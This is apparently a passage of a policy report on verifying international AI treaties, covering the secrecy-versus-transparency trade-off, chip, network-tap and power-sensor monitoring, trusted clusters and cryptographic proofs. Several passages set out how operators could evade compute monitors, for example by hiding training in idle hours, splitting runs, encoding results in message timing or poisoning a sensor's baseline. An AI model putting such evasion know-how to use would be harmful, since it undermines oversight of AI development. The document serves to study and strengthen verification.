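A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Suppose its log shows 6.1 million chip-hours of declared jobs, 0.3 million of repairs and 0.8 million of idle time. If the chips were secretly training a model during the "idle" hours, they could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed assumed earlier, or a fifth of the operations needed to train the model with 100 billion weights.

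Inspectors can check the log against the electricity meter, a method also used in South Africa. If a busy chip and its share of the cooling use 1 kilowatt, and a chip that is idle or under repair uses 0.3, the activity in the log would use about 6.4 gigawatt-hours in the month. With the secret training, the figure would be about 7.0, or 9 percent more. Inspectors could notice a gap of that size if they had already measured the cluster's normal consumption. They could not distinguish a smaller diversion of chip time from ordinary variation, because some jobs use more power than others.

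The balance doesn't show whether the operator labeled the logged jobs correctly. An operator could log a training run as a weather simulation with exactly the declared hours, and inspectors would have to replay part of the job to find out. A state could also divide one run into several. If the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, five jobs of 2.5 × 10²⁴ would each stay well below it but together exceed it. The log should therefore include a hash of the weights at the start and end of every training job, so that when one job begins with the weights another produced, inspectors can add their operations together.

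An undeclared cluster is like an unlogged attack, in that the records of the declared sites will be fully consistent without it. Inspectors can look for such a cluster only by other means, such as tracing chips from the factory.

Inspectors would also need the logs much sooner than in the glass-box scheme. They can examine a record of an attack months later, but the training run in the earlier example lasts only 17 days. To catch it before it ends, they would need hashes and meter readings from the data centre every few days.

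## What does a state give away when it opens its systems?

Most evidence of compliance also gives a rival other information, some of which would be useful in a war. For example, a data centre that sends inspectors meter readings every few days to show that it isn't hiding a training run also reveals how heavily it is using its chips.

Source code exposes weaknesses. British inspectors who examined Huawei's code reported the flaws they found to the companies that used the equipment, but inspectors from a rival state would have good reason to keep such flaws secret. Even the few lines that matter for compliance can help an enemy. An inspector who checks that a drone doesn't fire when it loses radio contact also sees what it does instead. If it circles for ten seconds and flies home, the enemy learns that jamming its radio will send it away.

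A state that hands over a model's weights hands over the capability itself. At two bytes per weight, the model with 100 billion weights from the earlier examples takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A rival with a copy could skip the 17 days of training on 10,000 chips and fine-tune the model for its own purposes. It could also look for ways to fool the original. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) describes how specially designed stickers on a street sign can make image-recognition software mistake the sign for something else. A speaker at a DARPA event in 2019 suggested that an enemy might disguise a tank as a delivery truck in this way. A rival with the weights could test millions of patterns in private.

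Training data can give away how a state gathers intelligence. Suppose an air force's labelled photographs include one of a rival's new radar, taken from ground level inside the rival's base. If the rival inspects the data, it will learn that someone has been taking photographs there. Gaps in the data can also reveal weaknesses, because the model probably can't recognise a launcher that appears in none of the photographs.

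Operational logs reveal operators' habits. In the earlier example of a drone strike, 44 seconds passed between the rocket launcher's appearance on the screen and the missile launch. From a few hundred such records, a rival could work out how quickly its own crews have to move and at what hours the operators are slowest. Altmann expects a delay of some months, but that wouldn't protect habits that change slowly.

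Data-centre logs are sensitive for other reasons. According to Daley, monitors could learn how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with shared research facilities, points out that the timing of computing jobs can reveal a research strategy even when the data and models stay sealed. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who come only to count chips may also notice which security systems protect the building.

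Missile inspections carried some of these risks. According to Vaynman, American and Soviet inspection teams routinely did some intelligence work, and both sides quietly accepted it. But an inspector who took neutron readings outside an SS-25 canister couldn't leave with the missile, and building a copy would have required a factory and years of work, whereas a copied AI model is ready to use. The use rule largely avoids this risk because inspectors don't need the weights, but a promise about how a model will behave would not avoid it.

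### Transparency against security

States spend heavily on arms, although an agreement to limit them could often leave both sides better off. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections. They built a mathematical model to explain why states seldom allow them.

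In the model, state A monitors and state B may arm. They are bargaining over something both want, such as influence in a region, which is worth 1 in each period. Each period runs as follows:

1. A can take a costly action against B, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, which ends the game. Otherwise it offers B a share of what they are bargaining over.
2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
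3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to invest in arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ.
4. In the next period A receives a signal. If B has invested, the signal reveals it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. There are no false alarms.

B does best in a conflict if it has managed to arm. If it hasn't, it may be worse off for having opened its systems, because A can use what the monitoring revealed.

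Without a deal, B stays closed and invests in arms, and A may respond with a build-up or a war. In a deal, B refrains and A gives it a larger share in return. The deal holds only if τ is high enough to deter B from cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If A can meet this requirement with spies and satellites, B can stay closed. Otherwise B has to open itself, and the deal must also meet a security requirement. In slightly simplified notation, this is

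1 + δ*W*(τ) − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ).

The discount factor δ is below 1 because states value the future less than the present. *W*(τ) is what A can expect from a conflict when B is open to level τ. *N* is what B can expect from a conflict once it has armed, and *V* is what B can expect if its attempt to arm fails after the deal has collapsed. The right-hand side is everything there is to share, now and in the future, which comes to 10 when δ is 0.9.

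The left-hand side is the sum of what each state could get by breaking the deal openly. A would exploit what it has learned, and B would shut the inspectors out and arm. If the sum exceeds 10, no division of 10 can satisfy both states. More openness raises *W*(τ), so there is a highest level of monitoring that B can safely allow. A deal with inspections is possible only if this level is at least as high as the level needed to deter cheating. An online appendix by Coe and Vaynman extends the model to two states that may both arm, and the main results still hold.

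In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, imperfect monitoring could always make a deal possible, however tempting cheating was. A could check B's compliance instead of trusting B. Deals fail because A can't credibly promise not to exploit what it sees, so inspections give B more reason to distrust A even as they give A less reason to distrust B.

A simpler version leaves out the bargaining. Let *D*(*a*) be the chance that a level of access *a* exposes cheating, *L*(*a*) the security that the inspected state loses, and *S* what the deal saves it. A deal is possible if at least one level of access satisfies both

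*D*(*a*) ≥ the chance of detection that the other side requires, and

*L*(*a*) < *S*.

Suppose a limit on large training runs would save a state 10 billion dollars a year, and its rival requires an 80 percent chance of catching a violation. The table gives invented figures for one data centre, with losses in billions of dollars a year.

| Access | Chance of exposing cheating | Loss if the site is purely civilian | Loss if an intelligence agency also uses it |
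|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Visits to count chips | 60% | 2 | 6 |
| Visits and job logs | 85% | 5 | 14 |
| Everything, including weights | 99% | 30 | 40 |

Visits and job logs make a deal possible at the civilian site. No level of access makes one possible at the shared site, even though neither state intends to cheat and both would gain from a deal.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where other secrets are kept close to what is being inspected, and where the forbidden activity is small or quick. They compare a ban on making uranium or plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors can monitor production at a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to find weapons work. By the same reasoning, states should find it easier to accept inspections of large training runs than of fine-tuning,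 which takes minutes and can happen almost anywhere.

### Bare cupboards and palaces

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Limits on military aircraft would have required inspections, because a factory could switch from making civilian planes to making bombers.

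Britain resisted inspections because it wanted to hide weakness. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1932 memorandum in which the Admiralty reported that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, and that it could accept this only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain had guaranteed France's security against German attack, and ministers discussed the danger that inspectors would show France how little the guarantee was worth. A state whose military AI works less well than it claims would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

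Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after suspending its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and his palaces were large enough to conceal forbidden work. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

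In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, the Americans proposed inspecting a single production plant, with a sensor to detect banned missiles leaving it. This might have missed some violations, but both sides now considered the risk to their secrets small, and they signed the treaty in 1987.

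The cases fit the theory well, but they don't establish how much it explains. The arms races in them account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Evidence on the Soviet side is also thin for the early Cold War, where Coe and Vaynman rely partly on public statements. A government that didn't want a treaty might have made the same complaints about spying.

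### When better analysis makes a deal harder

A state that gives up some secrecy for a treaty has to estimate what the other side will learn. Vaynman argues that AI makes this difficult. States used to know fairly well what they needed to hide, but with software that combines many sources, the other side may be able to use details that look harmless.

For example, a data centre might report only one number a week, the chip-hours it used for training. If the number stays near the maximum for five weeks and then drops, a large run has probably ended. An analyst who combines the reports with job advertisements and satellite pictures might guess what the model is for and when it will enter service. Daley adds that a rival can store the reports and analyse them again with future systems, so the state has to allow for abilities that don't exist yet.

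The same software would also catch more violations. Daley argues that these effects reinforce each other. A state that fears what a rival will infer restricts the data it provides, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, much as opponents of a nuclear test ban did around 1963. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the original fear, so a better monitoring system can make agreement less likely.

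Nobody has observed this loop, because no state has yet monitored another's AI under a treaty. The loop also depends on which kind of data the better software analyzes. If it gets more out of satellite images, which a state can collect without permission, the need for inspectors may fall. Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely for this reason, but expects AI on balance to make them less likely. Daley's loop seems most plausible for agreements that, like the development rule, depend on data from inside a rival's buildings.

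Vaynman calls the remedy "demonstrable control," meaning that the inspected state can limit what the other side collects and can see that the limit holds. A fixed camera with a known lens offers a lot of this control. A human inspector offers less, because the hosts can confiscate the inspector's notes but can't erase what the inspector remembers. AI tools offer even less, because the monitoring state would have to reveal its own technology to prove what the tools can't extract.

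Daley develops this into a requirement, which he calls filterability, for the whole inspection system. Inspectors should be able to learn whether a state is complying without getting the other information, and the state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. For the drone that loses radio contact, a filtered check would confirm that it doesn't fire without revealing that it flies home. Existing rules rely more on promises. The IAEA, for instance, must take "every precaution" to protect the secrets it learns, according to a passage quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

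Daley admits that filterability against a determined state "remains conjecture" when monitoring advanced AI computing. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not in a complete system that a foreign intelligence service is trying to exploit. Safeguards on inspectors' data also can't control what that service infers from other sources. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, is cautiously optimistic about AI verification, but would be surprised if the tools industry has built so far protected secrets as well as states demand in arms control. Engineers may improve the tools, for instance with methods that prove a claim without showing the underlying data.

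No safeguard can remove all of the exposure. A state that agrees to inspections of its data centres has to disclose their locations, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Disclosure gives away little about sites that satellites can already see, but much more about hidden ones.

### The leader's reasons to refuse

After the summit with Xi in September 2026, Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. He put the American lead at a year or more. He was speaking about cooperation in general, not about weapons inspections.

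A leading state gives away more by opening its systems because others have more to copy. It may also not want the agreement. Daley assumes that both states value an early warning of each other's progress, but concedes that this may be false. If a large lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading state gains nothing from monitoring that would help its rival react in time. Trump's remarks fit both explanations. He said in the same conversation that the United States would not put on the brakes, and that other countries wanted to stop its progress because it was ahead.

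Even a leading state that wants to reduce the risk of disaster can't be sure that openness would help. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race for a powerful and dangerous military technology, in which states can gain speed by sacrificing safety. In the model, revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending partly on whether the rivals turn out to be far apart in capability.

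### Secrecy or lack of interest?

Some writers doubt that secrecy is the main obstacle to an agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that both sides must be open to a deal before inspections and spying become a concern. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI far more capable than humans, describes a lack of political will as a greater barrier than technical difficulty.

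The paper's argument rests on a simple game. If both states hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. It can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. Even quite poor verification could provide that much confidence.

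The result depends on the payoffs. If a lone racer could get 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice at every value of *p*, and even perfect inspections would not persuade a state to stop voluntarily. A leader who expects a decisive advantage faces something like these payoffs. *The Manhattan Trap* is also optimistic about arms control only for superhuman AI, which it argues states could separate from their other secrets. For AI in general, it accepts Coe and Vaynman's trade-off and predicts that arms control will fail.

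Historians point to motives for arms control that have little to do with secrets. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that states also negotiate to gain an advantage, and Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still prefer a treaty as the cheaper way to get it. They also think domestic quarrels over arms control are so bitter only because the trade-off keeps either state from allowing inspections that would satisfy the other's hawks.

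Their own account of the INF talks partly supports the sceptics. Soviet leaders dropped their opposition to inspections after concluding that the military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspections would embarrass it without changing the balance of power. The secrecy argument, which the military had made to its own government, was at least partly an excuse.

Companies can also object that inspections would expose their secrets. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets. Fujimoto and Benz note that private companies lead the development of AI, unlike that of nuclear weapons. Governments would therefore probably hear similar objections to inspections of data centres.

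Public refusals alone can't separate the two explanations, but three other kinds of evidence could help:

- **What a state accepts.** If secrecy is the obstacle, states should accept limits that others can check from outside and refuse similar limits that need inspectors. If they lack interest, they should refuse both. The interwar treaties fit the first pattern, although warships also differed from aircraft in cost and military value.
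- **What it offers instead.** A state that worries about its secrets has reason to propose narrower inspections, as the United States did in 1986. One that doesn't want a treaty has reason to reject every version or keep raising its demands.
- **What changes its mind.** If a new method protects the secrets and the state still refuses, secrecy was probably not the main reason. A new leader who accepts the old method points the same way. The INF talks are ambiguous here, because the inspections became less intrusive after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power.

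The United States and China could produce some of this evidence without giving away much by letting each other check the approval step on one type of drone that each is about to retire. A successful trial would be weak evidence that they would open newer weapons, which contain more valuable secrets. But if either government refused even this, fear of espionage would not be a convincing explanation.

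## Can compliance be proved without handing over the secrets?

Weapons scientists have long faced this problem with nuclear warheads. When two states agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector has to confirm that each object is a real warhead, since a state could otherwise dismantle dummies and keep its weapons. But a measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead also reveals part of its design, which could help another state build one or find its weak points.

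The classic solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the secret object and shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a failure. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) distinguishes two ways to decide which light to show. In the attribute approach, the device checks a few agreed characteristics, such as the mass of plutonium and the ratio of two of its isotopes. In the template approach, it compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The template approach is harder to fool, but it is worthless if the template is itself a dummy.

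The central difficulty is that both sides have to trust the device. The host has to worry that a device built by the inspectors secretly stores the measurements, while the inspectors have to worry that one built by the host shows green for a dummy. Each side would like to take the device apart, but the host won't let the inspectors take it home once it has measured a warhead. Even taking it apart may not show whether it can be trusted. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that nobody can yet fully inspect a modern digital chip, whose parts are less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. It proposes simpler analogue circuits, which rejected a dummy made of depleted uranium when the template was highly enriched uranium.

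In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a device that never measures the secret at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where it means a proof that a claim is true which gives away nothing else. In simplified form, with invented numbers, it works like this:

1. The host secretly loads two detectors with a "negative" of the warhead. Where 300 neutrons would pass through the warhead, the detector starts at 700. Where 450 would pass through, it starts at 550.
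2. The inspector decides at random which detector goes behind the template and which goes behind the object under inspection.
3. A neutron beam passes through both objects and adds to the counts.
4. The inspector reads the detectors. If both objects are genuine, every spot shows about 1,000, an even grey that contains no information about the design.

A dummy that let 400 neutrons through where a warhead lets 300 through would produce a spot of 1,100. The host could prepare a special negative to hide this, but wouldn't know which detector the inspector would put behind the dummy, so the trick would have a 50 percent chance of failing. *ZKPs* (2020), which describes the same scheme with photographic film, notes that repetition improves the odds of catching a cheat. After ten rounds, a cheating host would have about one chance in a thousand of escaping detection.

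*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that demonstrated key parts of the protocol. The host has to guard the negatives before the inspection because they encode the warhead's design. The inspection itself never measures the secret, so nobody has to protect it afterwards, which is a great advantage over an information barrier. However, no state has yet tried to verify another's dismantling of warheads under an arms control agreement, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography*.

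The secrets in military AI are already digital, so inspectors can't avoid electronics altogether. But cryptography can sometimes remove the need for both sides to trust the same technology. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking warheads that combines different hash functions, including the Russian standard GOST, so that each side can rely on one it trusts.

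### Four questions about a data centre

Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND and elsewhere set out the fullest framework for AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. It starts from what a state has declared about its large data centres and asks four questions:

- Did the declared work really happen as declared?
- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
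- Does the state have other data centres that it hasn't declared?

A cheater will exploit whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering, so answering three of them very well doesn't help much if they neglect the fourth.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as electric current. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three layers each had a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, together they would have a 97 percent chance. But independence is doubtful for some layers. Taps and sensors would probably both send their data to the same secure computers for analysis, so a state that corrupted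 those computers would weaken both layers.

The framework covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. So it suits the development rule, under which states declare large training runs, much better than the use rule, where compliance can depend on a few lines of software in a drone.

### Security features in the chip

A chip with secure boot starts only if its basic software carries a valid digital signature. Approved software could keep a record of the chip's work and sign certificates with a key locked inside the chip. A certificate might confirm to an inspector that the model with a certain hash produced a certain answer, without revealing anything about the model's weights.

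A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties combine secrets without revealing them to each other. The owner supplies an encrypted model, the inspectors supply encrypted test questions, and the chip decrypts both only for a program that the two sides have read and approved, then releases the score. The UK AI Security Institute has used this method in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. Those partners wanted the test to work, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the method would withstand a hostile state.

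Confidential computing requires both sides to trust the companies that designed and made the chip. Nvidia and Huawei have each built or announced versions of it, but the United States is unlikely to accept a certificate that depends on a Huawei chip, and China has similar reasons to doubt Nvidia. Even chips without a deliberate back door have flaws. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. A manufacturer usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after the chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at 30,000 dollars each would cost 120 billion dollars. In its 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that confidential computing would keep secrets safe from every state.

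Engineers could make chips that block forbidden work or stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. Licensing would help with undeclared data centres, because a hidden chip would soon stop working. But whoever issues the licences could also switch off a rival's computers in a crisis. One suggested safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Taps on the cables

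Inspectors can monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre instead of relying on its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a scheme for hashing all of this traffic. The inspectors receive only the hashes and the times, while the owner keeps the traffic.

The design avoids the shared-device problem by having no processor that both sides must trust. The light carrying a hash to the inspectors first passes through an optical splitter, a passive part that sends a copy of the beam to the owner. The owner calculates the same hash and confirms that nothing else is going out. The two sides can generate the random numbers the equipment needs by flipping a coin electronically. Each picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, so neither can steer the result.

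The equipment also has to stop the owner from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. The owner could hide them in message fields that a sender can fill in freely, or encode them in the pauses between messages, so the equipment overwrites these fields and evens out the timing. It leaves users' typed requests unchanged. It could in principle reword them without changing their meaning, but this might make the service worse.

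Taps at the edge of a building can catch the results of secret work leaving it, but they can't show that no secret work took place inside. The owner could also carry a finished model out on a disk, so inspectors have to watch the doors as well as the cables. Taps between individual chips would reveal much more, but Baker and colleagues note that engineers would have to redesign some of the data centre's most advanced hardware to fit them.

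### Sensors on the power supply

A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs one to answer questions, and a sensor outside the chip can record the pattern without relying on the owner's software. Earlier studies trained a program on examples of permitted and forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that such programs usually do well, but one detected only 43 percent of model training disguised in a way that its examples hadn't included.

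Kimpson tried the opposite approach, recording only the permitted work and raising an alarm at anything else. The test used a current probe on one Nvidia H200 chip and 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It also detected at least 99.9 percent of the training disguised in any of five ways, although it had been given no examples of those disguises.

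The sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a low rate for a single chip. In a data centre with 10,000 chips and a sensor on each, the same rate would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating anything.

The monitor also depends on recordings that include all the permitted work and nothing else. If inspectors forget to record a permitted task, the monitor raises the alarm whenever that task runs, so they soon notice the omission. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and fail to raise the alarm when it happens again. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running a known training job and checking whether the alarm goes off. Kimpson didn't test the monitor against an operator who adjusts the disguise in response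 to it.

Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder than recognising its type. The earlier comparison of a data centre's logs with its electricity meter assumed that a busy chip uses a fixed amount of power, but an operator can cheat by doing the declared work with less energy per operation and using the energy saved for something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work this could allow on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9 percent when inspectors could also replay the declared work and the operator was under the tightest restrictions.

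That is a large improvement, but 5.9 percent of a big data centre is still a lot of computing. If the same share applied to the cluster of 10,000 H100s in the earlier examples, an operator could hide up to 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations a month, enough to train the model with 100 billion weights in about four months.

Sensors also leak secrets, because researchers have worked out the structure of models from the magnetic fields around a chip. An owner would therefore want to keep the readings on site and send out only the alarms. The inspectors, in turn, have to trust that nobody has tampered with the sensor.

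### A computer in a locked room

Replay and most analysis of sensor data require a computer with access to the owner's secrets. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" for this purpose. The inspectors provide and control the machines, so they can trust the results. The owner controls the room around the machines, searches people as they leave, blocks radio signals and limits what goes out over the cable. This allows the machines to process all the secret data without releasing more than the owner permits.

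The owner can calculate how much information the inspectors' verdicts could leak. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits, while a verdict of pass or fail is one bit. After 3,200 verdicts the inspectors would have 400 bytes, so they couldn't steal the model this way. But even one bit can reveal a secret. If the test is whether a model recognises a new type of submarine, a rival can learn something useful from the answer. The owner therefore needs some control over the questions, but an owner who knows them exactly can prepare the model to pass. A compromise is to let the owner approve the type of test and the form of the answer without seeing the individual questions.

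The choice of chips is also a problem, because the owner's software runs on the owner's type of chip, which the inspectors may not trust. The inspectors could imitate that chip on their own machines, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating an AI chip takes about 10,000 times the normal computing. Instead, the inspectors could have the owner convert the code to run on the inspectors' chips, and then allow for small differences in the results.

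The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes an "AI inspector" that could work there. It would read the sensitive material, report only whether the agreement had been breached, and then have its memory wiped. The inspector might be able to answer much subtler questions than a fixed test could, but both sides would have to trust the same AI model, which is harder to examine than any warhead detector.

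### Proof by mathematics

A cryptographic proof comes closest to removing the need for a shared device. The owner's computer turns a calculation into a very large set of equations, which hold only if every step was correct, and produces a short proof that they hold. The inspector can check the proof on an ordinary laptop. The proof might show that the model with a known hash gave a certain answer to a certain question, without revealing the weights. The two sides still have to agree that the equations describe the right calculation, but both can read them.

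Such proofs take a lot of computing power. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. A modern AI chip can run the same pass in about a second or less, so the proof took roughly a thousand times as long. At that ratio, proving all of the earlier 17-day training run would occupy the same 10,000 chips for more than 46 years.

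Inspectors could ask for proofs of only a random sample of segments, as they would with replay. If the developer had to prove 300 of 100,000 segments, the proofs would take about three times as much computing as the whole training run. That is no longer absurd, but few developers would accept it. The estimate assumes that proving training multiplies the computing by as much as proving a model's answers does, and it may multiply it by more.

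Ansari puts cryptographic proofs of training among the mechanisms that treaties need most and that are least mature. Like replay, a valid proof can confirm the declared work but does not show what else the chips did. The declared work may also be less than it seems. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which a "hollow" model passed proofs of this kind with little computation.

### From declaration to verdict

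Suppose a state declares that one of its data centres ran only an approved model in November. With all the equipment in place, the check might go as follows:

1. In October, inspectors test the model in the trusted cluster and keep its hash.
2. The state declares that the data centre's 10,000 chips will run only this model, and stores every request and answer.
3. During November, taps hash the traffic and sensors record the current.
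4. In December, the inspectors pick 3,200 records at random. The owner brings these and the weights into the trusted cluster.
5. The cluster confirms that the weights match the October hash and the records match the taps' hashes. It then repeats the requests and compares the answers.
6. The inspectors work out how much computing the declared traffic needed and whether the sensors leave room for anything else.
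7. The cluster releases its verdict, and the owner checks that nothing else goes with it.

If one record in a thousand were false, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record. The inspectors would not have seen any requests, answers or weights.

The sixth step is the weakest, because the sampled records can all be genuine while some of the chips do other work that never crosses the taps. A careful verdict would therefore be "no discrepancy found, and at most 6 percent of capacity unexplained". The 6 percent figure depends on how well the best laboratory result carries over to a real site, and whether it is acceptable depends on what a state could do with that much capacity.

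The verdict also doesn't show what people used the model for. A model could pass its tests as a translator and then be used to pick targets. The cluster could search the sampled requests for signs of this, if the state agreed.

For the use rule, a locked room might be more useful than taps or sensors. The owner could load the code that controls a drone's weapon release, and an agreed program could check whether any command to fire can get through without a human's approval. The inspectors would leave with only the answer and a hash of the approved code, which is the kind of filtered check Daley asks for. Nobody seems to have built such a program.

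### What exists in late 2026

In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed what engineers still had to develop, including suitable taps and sensors, software to analyse what they record, tamper-proof cases for servers, clusters that both sides could secure, and a way to check a finished chip against its published design. They thought a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers made substantial progress.

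Some of these parts are now being built and tested. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with replay on a rack of H200 chips, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, and it also hosts the chip that Kimpson measured. The same article describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment on servers with H100 chips. The site is more informative than a developer's demonstration because that team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The tap design that needs no shared processor has not been built, though its developers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

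All this is tiny compared with what a treaty would need. IFP estimated in 2026 that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and that most promising ideas have no working prototype. Hardware is one obstacle, since a single rack of advanced chips can cost more than 3 million dollars and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP recommends that the US government form a consortium with industry, offer prizes and start research programmes at DARPA and the National Science Foundation, but these proposals have not yet been funded.

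Political demand for verification has grown faster than the field. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development in a controlled way. Fortune (2026) reports that their letter calls for international coordination on the tools. It also reports that no company wants to slow down alone, and that the companies hope for neutral guidance to verify that everyone is slowing down.

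Almost nobody in China seems to be working on this kind of verification, which may matter more than the shortage of money, because American engineers can't determine on their own whether Chinese engineers would trust a device. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, says the participants largely agreed on a first product, but it calls the Chinese community for treaty verification "essentially nonexistent".

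Published estimates of readiness differ quite a lot:

| Technique | Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Baker and colleagues (2025) | Ansari (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Basic versions soon, perhaps not secure against states | Some in use, but unlikely to be robust | Counting operations on the chip needs 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Separate devices that monitor a chip's data | One version testable within two years and possible to add to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Still needs research and development |
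| Power readings | Likely difficult against a state that cheats | Unsolved technical problems | Ready for coarse detection, less so for identifying AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "ready". Ansari's most favourable rating for power readings assumes that a rough answer is enough, while Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheat is a well-resourced government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's experts similarly disagreed about mechanisms built into hardware. The optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible.

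Ansari proposes a less demanding standard, under which equipment must show when someone has tampered with it, as the IAEA's seals do, but need not be tamper-proof. This seems sensible where inspectors visit often enough to check the seals. It does less to protect secrets, because an owner who discovers that a device has leaked the weights can't get them back.

### Inspectors in place of technology

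Scher and Thiergart counter this pessimism by arguing that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors in a data centre can already count the chips, install cameras and check seals. If they don't trust a chip's reported location, they can go and look at it.

They can also restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow cable to the outside. To train one large model together, the groups would have to keep exchanging adjustments to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, sending one full set of adjustments at two bytes each would take about 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second cable. The same cable could carry about 30 million word fragments a second, so the chips could still run a model that answers questions. Inspectors would need to see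 the cables but not the code. The method may become less effective as developers find ways to train models with less communication.

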